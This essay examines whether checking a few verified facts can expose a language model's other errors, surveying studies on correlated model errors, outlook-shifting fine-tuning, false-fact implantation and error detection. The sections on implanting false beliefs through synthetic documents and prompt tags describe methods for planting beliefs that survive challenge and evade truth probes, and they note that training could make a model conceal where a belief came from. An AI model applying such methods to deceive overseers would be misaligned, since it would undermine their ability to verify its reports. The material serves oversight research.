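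A newer and more specialized test gives a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among all 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

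The vote beat the average model, which scored about 0.75, but 15 models with that accuracy and independent errors would produce a correct majority about 98 percent of the time. Some shared errors came from faults in the test. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". There were too few such questions to explain the overall result.

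Voting has also brought little or no gain in other fields. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), groups of three models answering medical questions were on average less accurate than their best member. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that a weighted vote among 17 models that answer questions about images gained only 0.41 percentage points over the best model, partly because similar models from one family could outvote a correct answer.

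Adding models helps little because their errors are correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that N voters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured correlations of about 0.37 to 0.60 between the errors of different models estimating unknown quantities. At those values, 15 models are equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.4 independent ones, and no number of models can be equivalent to more than 2.7. Asking one model repeatedly is usually worse. *Multi-agent Scaling* reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model, so any number of repetitions is equivalent to between one and two independent answers.

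*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the accuracy of a vote also has a ceiling when part of each model's tendency to err comes from a common source. If each model is right 75 percent of the time and the common source accounts for 60 percent of the variance in that tendency, a vote among an unlimited number of models would still be right only about 81 percent of the time. Voting works much better when wrong answers scatter, as they often do when the answer is a number. The correct answer can then win with less than half of the votes.

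### Why agreement does not expose shared errors

To see the connection to rank, suppose three models judge four statements, and we record their answers in a table, writing 1 for "true" and −1 for "false".

| Statement | Model A | Model B | Model C | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

If all the answers were correct, the three models' columns would form a table of rank one. Model B's mistake on statement 4 raises the rank to two. The shared mistake on statement 3 doesn't raise the rank, because a row of three matching answers fits the pattern whether they are right or wrong. Fitting a rank-one table would therefore reveal model B's mistake but miss the shared one. Adding more models would not help if they also got statement 3 wrong.

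Agreement is still some evidence of truth. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found that the answers a model repeated more consistently were more likely to be right, but the correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on the science questions, but no more accurate. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of the science cases, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller check with Claude models suggested that models from different companies share some confident errors.

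The same problem arises when one model is used to grade another, which is common practice. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its answers as the answer key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because each judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. They also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each combination of judge and model against verified answers.

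An anchor can expose an error that many models share. If a lawyer verifies the answer to one of the Colombian questions, we know which of the 15 models got it wrong. But this settles only that question. The 87 percent figure describes how different models answer the same question, while sparse anchoring depends on how well one model's error on a question predicts its errors on others. Two models that learned from the same unreliable web pages, for instance, could make identical mistakes on all 305 questions even if each mistake had a separate cause. The lawyer would then still have to check the other 304 answers one by one.

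## How far a change to a few beliefs spreads

Two errors can occur together without one causing the other. A student who missed a month of school may be wrong about both photosynthesis and the French Revolution, but a lesson on photosynthesis won't correct the error about the Revolution. To find out whether changing one belief changes others (Converse's dynamic constraint), researchers have to change a belief and then ask about the others. They usually change it by *fine-tuning*, training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples.

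### Inference and entanglement

Suppose a model believes that a bridge opened in 1932, and its developers correct the date to 1923. The model also knows that a tower opened in 1928. If it now answers that the bridge is older than the tower, the correction has spread by *inference*, because the new answer follows from the corrected date and the tower's date. If the model starts giving a different date for a bridge in another country, the correction has spread by *entanglement*. The model stores the two bridges' dates in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the other, even though the corrected date implies nothing about the foreign bridge.

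Only inference helps with sparse anchoring, because an inferential link holds in the world as well as in the model. Someone who has verified both opening dates can work out which structure is older without consulting the model. If the model reliably draws such inferences, its errors come in predictable groups. For example, if it wrongly dates the bridge to 1932, it will also wrongly identify the tower as older, so checking the date exposes both errors. If the model doesn't draw the inference, the two answers can vary independently, and it may get the date wrong and the comparison right, or the reverse.

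If a model's dates for two bridges are entangled, verifying one date doesn't show whether the model is right about the other, and correcting one could move the other closer to the truth or further away. If most of the model's other beliefs were right to begin with, entanglement will usually make them less accurate.

### Changing a whole outlook

Fine-tuning on a very small set of examples can change a model's answers on almost every subject. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the model replies with an obsolete 19th-century name. Afterwards, the model also answered questions about other subjects as if it were the 19th century. It listed the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of U.S. states as 38, which was correct only between 1876 and 1889.

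Training on other narrow topics had similar effects. After learning to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, the model behaved as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s. After learning to name only Israeli dishes, it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Inside the model, features related to Israel in general became more active, but features related to Israeli food did not.

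Betley and colleagues suggest that the model had learned something about the speaker. An old name for a bird implies nothing about the number of American states, but it is evidence that the speaker is from the 19th century. Suppose a modern speaker would give an archaic bird name one time in 100, and a 19th-century speaker would always give one. Ten examples would then multiply the odds that the speaker is from the 19th century by 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

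But the examples fit equally well with a speaker who is old-fashioned about birds and modern about everything else. When two hypotheses predict the examples equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where they were before:

P(old-fashioned about everything | examples) / P(old-fashioned about birds only | examples) = P(old-fashioned about everything) / P(old-fashioned about birds only)

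The right-hand side is probably very large, because GPT-4.1 had learned from many texts by 19th-century speakers and presumably from none by people who speak as if they lived in the 19th century only when naming birds. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact, and they doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a theory that predicts how far the effect of a given set of examples will spread.

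Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found a similar effect for political opinions. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Even advice about vacations and food shifted. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, and accuracy on arithmetic word problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

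Putting five of the examples in the original model's prompt moved its opinions in the same directions, though much less, so the links between economic and other opinions must already have been in the model. Like the people Converse described, it had learned which opinions go together. But its other opinions changed more readily than those of the citizens and elites in Coppock and Green's experiments, who mostly revised only the opinion that the new information was about.

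A single position between left and right doesn't fully describe the change. Graham and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how extreme the models' answers were to two sets of leading questions, one inviting hard-right views and the other hard-left views. The right-leaning answers raised the hard-right score from 0.09 to 0.28, but also the hard-left score from 0.11 to 0.31. We would need at least one more number, perhaps for how readily the model goes along with a leading question. In the same project, a model that learned a snobbish taste for classical music moved right overall but left on the environment. Graham and colleagues say on a conference poster that the mechanism is still unknown and that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing.

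The most precise measurements concern beliefs about the self. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, took six such beliefs from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy. Three are negative (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and three are their opposites. They fine-tuned a separate version of each of ten models for each belief, using a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions expressed the belief but hardly ever named it.

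Each version then answered a questionnaire that described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. Many of the questions were about things the training had not covered, such as how to cope with the situation, what to remember about it and how to explain it. On these questions, the models chose the reply that matched their trained belief between 31 and 41 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent before training. Versions trained on emotionally neutral reactions did not show this shift.

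Of the models' choices that went to the three beliefs with the same tone, 46 to 52 percent went to the trained belief. The share would have been 33 percent if the training had only made the models gloomier or more cheerful. Wu and colleagues also compared the changes across the five kinds of question that the training had not covered. One pattern of change, multiplied by a different number for each kind of question, fitted the data as well as five separate patterns did, although both descriptions explained only 42 percent of the variation in a model left out of the fitting.

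The training also changed the models' answers outside the questionnaire. When asked factual questions that they could answer correctly, models trained to react as if they were incapable were about three to six times as likely to reply "I don't know" as models trained to seem capable.

Era, ideology and self-image therefore behave like a few shared factors that each affect many answers. Sparse anchoring could work well for errors that come from such a factor. If a model answers that the United States has 38 states, an overseer can guess that its answers about medicine, transport and the map of Europe will also be out of date. This is like finding that a model never carries when adding. However, the overseer should also ask about something other than birds before concluding that the model's whole outlook has changed.

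The factors don't affect many other beliefs. Arithmetic scores hardly changed in Graham and colleagues' experiment, and a model whose politics move to the left presumably keeps its old beliefs about the boiling points of solvents. If one of those beliefs was wrong, knowing the model's politics won't reveal the error.

### Teaching a model one new fact

Particular facts spread much less easily. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model new facts such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK". They then asked it some questions whose answers were stated in the new fact and others whose answers had to be inferred from it. For example, a model that knows Starmer's party can combine that with the new fact to name the prime minister's party. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

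| | Answer stated in the fact | Answer only follows from the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| Fact placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuned with PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to repeat a fact but not to draw inferences from it. The model drew more inferences when the fact was in its prompt. PropMEND trains a second network to adjust the fine-tuning so that the model also learns the fact's consequences. On questions about those consequences, it did as well as putting the fact in the prompt. But in a separate test, accuracy on the consequences fell from 64.0 percent to 17.7 percent when both the people or places and the relationships were new to the second network.

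All the scores for consequences in the table are low partly because the model lacked other facts it needed. If it doesn't know who Starmer's siblings are, it can't name the prime minister's siblings, even if it has learned that Starmer is prime minister. Larger models know more and may also infer more.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They compared three methods of implanting 24 false facts, one at a time. The first states the fact in a persuasive prompt. The second, mechanistic editing, directly alters the weights the model uses to recall a fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that present the fact as true.

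The tests measured how far each fact had spread. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To test it, the model did tasks such as writing software for a smart oven, answered questions about consequences such as safety rules in a commercial bakery, and made rough estimates of figures such as a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that has absorbed the false fact should give a higher estimate.

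Prompts and synthetic documents both passed these tests for most of the facts, while mechanistic editing usually failed. A false law of gravity even affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Slocum and colleagues also challenged the model, for instance by telling it that its training had included something false or by having another model argue with it. Beliefs from prompts often collapsed when challenged, while those from documents mostly survived, though this depended on how plausible they were.

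| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the belief survive challenges? | Could a probe tell it from true facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | For 2 of 5 facts |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
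| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The last column comes from a separate experiment on a smaller Llama model, in which the researchers trained probes specifically to detect the implanted facts. Ordinary truth probes on the larger model did worse, usually classifying the implanted fact as true and the real one as false, except for the most egregious errors. The probability the original model assigned to the false version relative to the true one explained nearly 60 percent of the variation in most measures of success.

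An implanted belief can be brittle, as it was in the model with the false law of gravity. The model solved physics problems using an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force between them to one eighth instead of the correct one quarter. But when Slocum and colleagues gave it a text that stated this law and asked what was wrong with the text, it correctly identified the law as false. No single degree of belief predicts both kinds of answer. An overseer who only asked the model for a critique would conclude that it would use the right law, and would then trust its wrong calculations.

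These results are better evidence that a belief can have wide effects than that the model worked out those effects itself. Slocum and colleagues began each set of documents with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact was true, including some of its implications. They did this partly because a single changed fact leaves much undecided. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. The documents could therefore have taught the model some of the consequences directly.

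In another experiment that supports this reading, they kept the number of texts at 40,000 but replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the original description. The model answered direct questions about the false fact nearly as well as before, but it did much worse on tasks, consequences and estimates. Like Liu and colleagues' small model, it could learn a statement without learning to use it.

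### Facts supplied in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the same depth of belief without training separately on each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked the model about them. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

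On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The model also drew inferences from the facts in the tag. When the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model assumed the current year was 2023 and calculated that the company was 28 years old. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, it used most kinds of false fact nearly as often as models trained separately on each one. It gave in more easily when users pushed back and did worse with events dated after its training data.

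The model learned a general tendency to treat whatever was in the tag as true, and this tendency carried over from the training facts to new ones. It is another shared factor, like an era or a political outlook. It doesn't connect the facts to one another, so a researcher who wants the model to believe 500 unrelated things still has to state all 500.

The model's readiness to act on tagged facts may also be closer to obedience than to belief. The larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged fact about 90 percent of the time, but at most 20 percent of the time did it act on the fact without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger reduced these citations in the smaller model by penalizing them in a further round of training, but they warn that this could teach a model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes.

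The most useful result here for sparse anchoring is that models reason fairly well from a fact in the prompt. An overseer could put verified facts in the prompt and have the model infer what follows, which might correct some answers that fine-tuning would miss. This can help only with answers that follow from those facts. For example, a verified founding date for Apple settles the company's age, but not who designed its first logo.

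### Damage to unrelated facts

Entanglement seems to be much more common than inference after fine-tuning. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 432,562 facts about roughly 100,000 people, places and things. Facts that share one of these entities are one step apart, so "Paris is the capital of France" is one step from any other fact about Paris or France. They fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false updates such as "Lyon is the capital of France", and then asked them about facts one to five steps from the updated ones.

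In about 139,000 tests of facts that a model had answered correctly before the update, the model got 36 percent wrong afterwards. The rate ranged from 21 percent for Gemma-4-31B to 52 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. Hardly any of these changes can be inferences, since moving France's capital to Lyon has no bearing on most facts five steps away. Confusion between similar names also explains few of them. When the names were very similar, 64 percent of answers changed, but such pairs made up less than 1 percent of the total.

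Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular if many other facts in the graph have the same answer, such as "United States". In all four models, an update was more likely to corrupt popular facts than rare ones. Updating a popular fact also tended to do more damage to other facts, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Correcting a model through its most central facts is therefore likely to disturb more of its other facts than correcting it through rare ones.

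Zhang and colleagues then tried to limit the damage by holding some facts fixed. During an update, they penalized the model for changing its answers to 100 chosen questions. They call these facts "anchors", but the method preserves the model's existing answers whether or not they are true. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong in Qwen3.5-9B.

| Facts held fixed | One step away | Five steps away | Average |
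|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Random | 82.0 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| Rare | 92.5 | 65.2 | 71.6 |
| Popular | 81.1 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Popular facts worked best, and holding as few as five of them fixed helped. So a few facts do have some influence on many others. But even with 100 popular facts fixed, the model lost about two thirds of the correct answers in the test.

Much of this damage may not travel along the links of the graph, since the error rate falls only from 79.6 percent at two steps to 74.6 percent at five. In another experiment, the researchers applied 100 updates at once and tested facts that shared no entity with any of them. Qwen3.5-9B lost about 90 percent of its correct answers with both sets of updates, while Gemma lost 77 percent with one and 9 percent with the other. These losses look more like general forgetting than like errors spreading between linked facts.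 Zhang and colleagues included 50 unrelated questions as a control for general forgetting, but they don't report the scores.

Hidden states predict more precisely which facts an edit will disturb. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's hidden state for each of 11,427 facts at a layer about a third of the way through the model. Their CLaRE score for a pair of facts is the cosine of the angle between the two hidden states. They used five mechanistic editing methods to change facts in three older models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how much each edit changed the model's output for other facts.

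The rank correlation between the score and the size of the change ranged from about 0.7 to 0.92, depending on the model, the editing method and the measure of change. A layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper gives somewhat lower values for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71. Pairs with a score below 0.7 hardly affected each other, but the changes grew rapidly above that score.

When Baser and colleagues linked every pair of facts with a score above 0.7, the resulting clusters included facts about different subjects. One cluster in the model GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 percent of its links joined facts about different subjects. Kate Winslet's British citizenship was linked to 1,257 other facts, or 11 percent of the collection. These links are based on similar hidden states rather than measured changes, and a high score indicates only a risk that editing one fact will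 change the other. In GPT2-XL, the facts about the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a score of 0.88, but after an edit that moved Denmark's capital to London, the probability the model gave to Stockholm changed by only about 7 percent.

Verifying Winslet's citizenship tells us nothing about the 1,257 other facts linked to it, because the links aren't inferential. The score predicts how much another answer will change but not whether it will become more accurate. It can still help a developer decide which facts to retest after a correction. Facts with similar hidden states might tend to be wrong together, which would be useful to an overseer, but neither Baser's group nor Zhang's tested this.

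### How stances differ from facts

A rough comparison suggests that changing a model's stance takes much less training text than teaching it a particular fact. The 208 bird names and the questions that prompted them come to perhaps 2,000 words, and training on them changed a model's answers on many subjects. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models typically adopted a single false fact only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or between 1 and 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is hundreds of times as much text as the bird-name set, although the models and the measures of success were different.

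This is probably because the bird names only had to select an outlook that GPT-4.1 had already learned from old texts, including its opinions and assumptions. A new fact about baking has no ready-made set of consequences, so the documents had to supply many of them. If the documents were too similar, the model mostly learned to repeat the fact.

Even a model's stances may not form a unified outlook until it is trained to have one. Before Wu and colleagues trained their ten models, no belief about the self dominated. The most common belief was the same for at most three of the five kinds of question, and in six of the models it changed with the instructions in the prompt. A strong shared factor appeared only after every training example had pushed in the same direction, and mixing in replies that expressed another belief weakened it. An ordinary model learns from writers of every era and opinion,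 so its errors may be less orderly than those of a model deliberately given an outlook.

Suppose, optimistically, that 20 yes/no choices about a model's outlook determine 300 of its 1,000 answers, and that the other 700 are unrelated facts. If each check settles one choice, 20 checks are enough for the 300 answers. The other 700 still need one check each, so the total is 720 instead of 1,000. Even if the overseer knew the model's outlook in advance, the total would fall only to 700.

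## Errors that touch few other beliefs

Unrelated facts need one check each because checking one doesn't reveal errors in the others. Suppose a model believes a minor composer was born on 14 March, when the true date is 4 March. We can correct the date, work out what follows from it, and count how many of the model's other answers would have to change. Hardly any would, since the composer's nationality, teachers, works and star sign stay the same. An *isolated error* is a false belief for which this count is close to zero. The count is much higher for the model that never carries when it adds, because correcting that one rule would change hundreds of sums.

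The number of other answers a correction changes depends on the size of the error as well as its subject. Correcting a 50-year error in the composer's birth year would also change who could have taught the composer and which wars the composer lived through. The count includes only answers that follow from the corrected fact, so it excludes any others that retraining the model might disturb through entanglement.

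Sparse anchoring, which uses a few verified facts to settle the rest, works only when errors affect many other beliefs. An isolated error is easy to miss, just as checking a few entries in a table can easily miss the only one that isn't zero.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Some facts can't be inferred from any pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call these arbitrary facts, and their main example is a person's birthday. Their mathematical model picks the correct answer to each question at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the answers to all other questions. Arithmetic, by contrast, follows rules, so a model can get a comparison right without having read it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give the example of 2.345754 < 8.754.

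An arbitrary fact can involve several free choices. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that general knowledge might narrow an institution's founding year to between 1500 and 2025. That leaves about 500 possibilities, or nine yes/no choices, so 1,000 founding years involve about 9,000 free choices.

Li also tested whether newer models store such facts more efficiently. On standard benchmarks, performance per parameter has been doubling about every three and a half months. But across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models were not detectably better than older ones of the same size at answering some 1,300 questions about such facts. If the facts followed from a hidden pattern, we might expect better training methods to have exploited it by now. The result doesn't show how common such facts are, because Li deliberately left out questions whose answers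 a model could derive.

A model can know an arbitrary fact only if it has read it, and Kalai and colleagues use this to link errors to facts that appear just once in the training text. Suppose ten training sentences each state somebody's birthday. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of people who appear nowhere else. If we remove one sentence at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the other nine don't mention the person it was about. We can therefore estimate, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, that the next such sentence has a 20 percent chance of being about somebody new. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20 percent of their questions will concern birthdays that the model has never read, and a guess at one of these has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

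Roughly stated, the theorem is that a calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Calibrated here means that the model gives confident answers about as often as its training text does. Ten sentences are far too few for the theorem to apply, but with 100 million examples, a share of 20 percent and perfect calibration, the formula gives an error rate of at least 18 percent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that would keep the rate to about 20.1 percent, so the bound is close to the lowest achievable rate. The errors fall mainly on facts that are missing from the training text, and the facts that appear once serve only to estimate how many are missing.

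In the simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the error rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples halved the error rate in some cases but made calibration worse. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of the theorem and found no statistical reason for models to make errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic facts such as sums.

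The theorem covers only base models, which are trained just to predict text. Developers can further train a model to answer "I don't know", which removes many of its guesses. Guesses are also fairly easy to catch. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. An error learned from a mistake in the training text is harder to catch, because the model may repeat it every time.

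Not every fact missing from the training text is arbitrary. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that in science, existing data often make some unseen statements more plausible than others without settling which are true. They trained models to propose materials with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, and the models recovered some results that appeared only after their training data ended. An overseer could likewise learn a little about one compound by verifying facts about similar ones. But if each plausible candidate has a 50 percent chance of being true, about half of the model's proposals will be false, and somebody still has to test each one to find out which.

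### Looking for 50 errors among 10,000 beliefs

Suppose a model has 10,000 beliefs, of which 50 are isolated errors, and a person checks 100 beliefs at random. Each check has a 0.5 percent chance of landing on an error, so the person will find 0.5 errors on average and has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Because the errors are isolated, finding one doesn't help the person locate the other 49.

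| Source of the errors | Wrong answers | Chance that 100 random checks find one | Errors that the first find can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 separate causes | 50 | 39 percent | 1 |
| One faulty rule | 50 | 39 percent | 50 |
| One faulty rule with wider effects | 500 | 99 percent | 500 |

If a faulty rule makes only 50 answers wrong, checking answers at random is no more likely to find one of them than to find one of 50 isolated errors. But a person who finds one and recognizes the rule behind it can correct all 50.

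If 50 of the 10,000 beliefs are wrong and the errors are isolated, 100 random checks will most likely find none of them. This proves little, because even if 300 beliefs were wrong, 100 checks would miss all of the errors about 5 percent of the time. More checking helps only slowly. The person would have to check about 9,860 beliefs to have an even chance of catching all 50 errors.

### Aiming the checks at doubtful beliefs

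An overseer could do better than random checking with some way of telling which beliefs have weak support. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, propose to judge a belief by how well the model knows the facts around it. For the question of which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the correct answer is Marcelo Viana, and the neighbouring questions ask about things such as Viana's career. If the model answers the main question correctly in a share p of repeated attempts, and m neighbouring questions in shares p₁ to pₘ, its neighbourhood consistency is

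p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

If a model always gets the main question right but gets three neighbouring questions right 100, 80 and 10 percent of the time, its score is 1 × (1 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 0.43.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model abandons beliefs with low scores when pressured. They took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the prompt showed other AI agents all giving the same wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. So a model can answer a question consistently and still abandon its answer when other agents disagree.

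They then used less interference and compared the 35 percent of facts with the highest neighbourhood consistency to the 35 percent with the lowest. Across four models, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percent for the high-scoring facts and by 23 to 29 percent for the low-scoring ones. The lowest-scoring facts also tended to be more obscure, with a median of about 4 on a ten-point scale of how widely known a fact is, compared with 7 for the highest-scoring.

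The experiment shows which true beliefs are fragile, but not which beliefs are false, because the model had answered every main question correctly beforehand. Computing the score also requires the correct answers, and an overseer who has them doesn't need the score. The score could instead measure agreement with the model's usual answer, but then the composer's wrong birthday would score well, because the model's correct beliefs about the composer's nationality, teachers and works fit the wrong date as well as the right one.

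In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) looked for weakly held beliefs in the hidden states of 16 models. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, including statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Then they retrained it on the same hidden states with the invented statements labelled as true. If a model separates truth clearly from everything else, this should hardly affect how the probe classifies real statements. Retraining changed 4.8 percent of the probe's judgements about the locations of cities, 12.2 percent of those about the uses of drugs, and 40.6 percent of those about the meanings of words. Labelling statements from well-known fiction as true instead changed at most 8.2 percent.

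The 40 percent figure has not held up. In a later version of the study, which covers 21 models, the share of true statements that the original probe accepted and the redrawn one rejected was almost always below 10 percent, for words as well as for cities and drugs. Unfamiliar statements still often caused more of these reversals than fictional ones, so the method may identify some beliefs that lie close to the boundary. But a false statement that a model confidently believes may lie well inside the "true" region, where a small shift in the boundary won't affect it.

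Errors that a model holds firmly are common, and larger models don't seem to make fewer of them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. It called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 attempts. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

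In four of the models tested, a detector that treats varied answers as a sign of error had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors. On self-consistent errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, overall no better than guessing. Probes trained on labelled examples from the same set of questions scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. Adding a probe of a second model as it read the first model's answer raised these scores to 0.81 to 0.93.

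A second model helps because it often doesn't share the error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues measured 60 percent agreement on one set of multiple-choice questions, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question offers few wrong answers to choose from. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the self-consistent errors were isolated, and some may come from misconceptions that affect many answers.

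Even a good detector leaves a lot to check. One with an AUROC of about 0.86 might flag 60 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the true beliefs. Among the 10,000 beliefs, it would flag 30 errors and 995 truths. A person who checked 100 of the flagged beliefs would find about three errors, compared with an average of half an error in 100 random checks. Each check would still settle only one belief, and the detector would miss the other 20 errors.

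### Whether an isolated error does any harm

An error can matter even when almost nothing else the model believes depends on it. Getting the composer's birthday wrong seems to matter little, but suppose the model believes that the daily dose of a certain drug is 7.5 milligrams when it is really 5. Every patient whose doctor relies on that answer would receive 50 percent too much of the drug. Yet correcting the error would not change the model's answers about what the drug treats, how it works or who discovered it. A tenfold error might conflict with something else the model knows, such as the tablet sizes that pharmacies stock, but this smaller one might not.

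We therefore learn little about the harm by counting the beliefs that depend on the dose. The harm depends on how many people act on the answer and what happens to them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about scoring models' answers. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, although both may affect equally few other beliefs.

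An overseer can respond by checking the highest-stakes beliefs one by one. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 beliefs are drug doses, and the 50 errors are no more common among doses than elsewhere. On average, one dose is wrong. Checking 200 beliefs at random would also find one error on average, but probably in a low-stakes belief, such as someone's birthday. Checking all 200 doses ensures that no wrong dose remains, though about 49 errors remain among the other 9,800 beliefs.

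Web search can make these checks take less work, but each fact still needs its own search, so the total work grows with the number of facts. Search also can't help when no reliable source gives the answer, as with a new drug whose correct dose nobody has established.

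## Groups of beliefs with no link between them

Checking one statement about a drug dose doesn't tell us whether the next is true, because neither follows from the other. To count the checks that a set of beliefs needs, we can draw each statement as a point and join two points with a line whenever the truth value of one fixes that of the other. A "same" line joins statements that are both true or both false, and an "opposite" line joins statements of which exactly one is true. A component is a connected piece of the drawing.

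The following six statements form two components.

1. Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer.
2. Tom Cruise is one of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's children.
3. Tom Cruise's mother is someone other than Mary Lee Pfeiffer.
4. The bridge is older than the tower.
5. The tower is newer than the bridge.
6. The tower is at least as old as the bridge.

"Same" lines join statements 1 to 2 and 4 to 5, and "opposite" lines join 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. Of the 64 ways to label the six statements true or false, only four agree with all the lines.

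| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false | true | true | false |
| B | true | true | false | false | false | true |
| C | false | false | true | true | true | false |
| D | false | false | true | false | false | true |

If we verify statement 1, only A and B remain. This also settles statements 2 and 3, so we don't need to check them, but we still know nothing about the bridge. Checking any one of statements 4, 5 and 6 decides between A and B.

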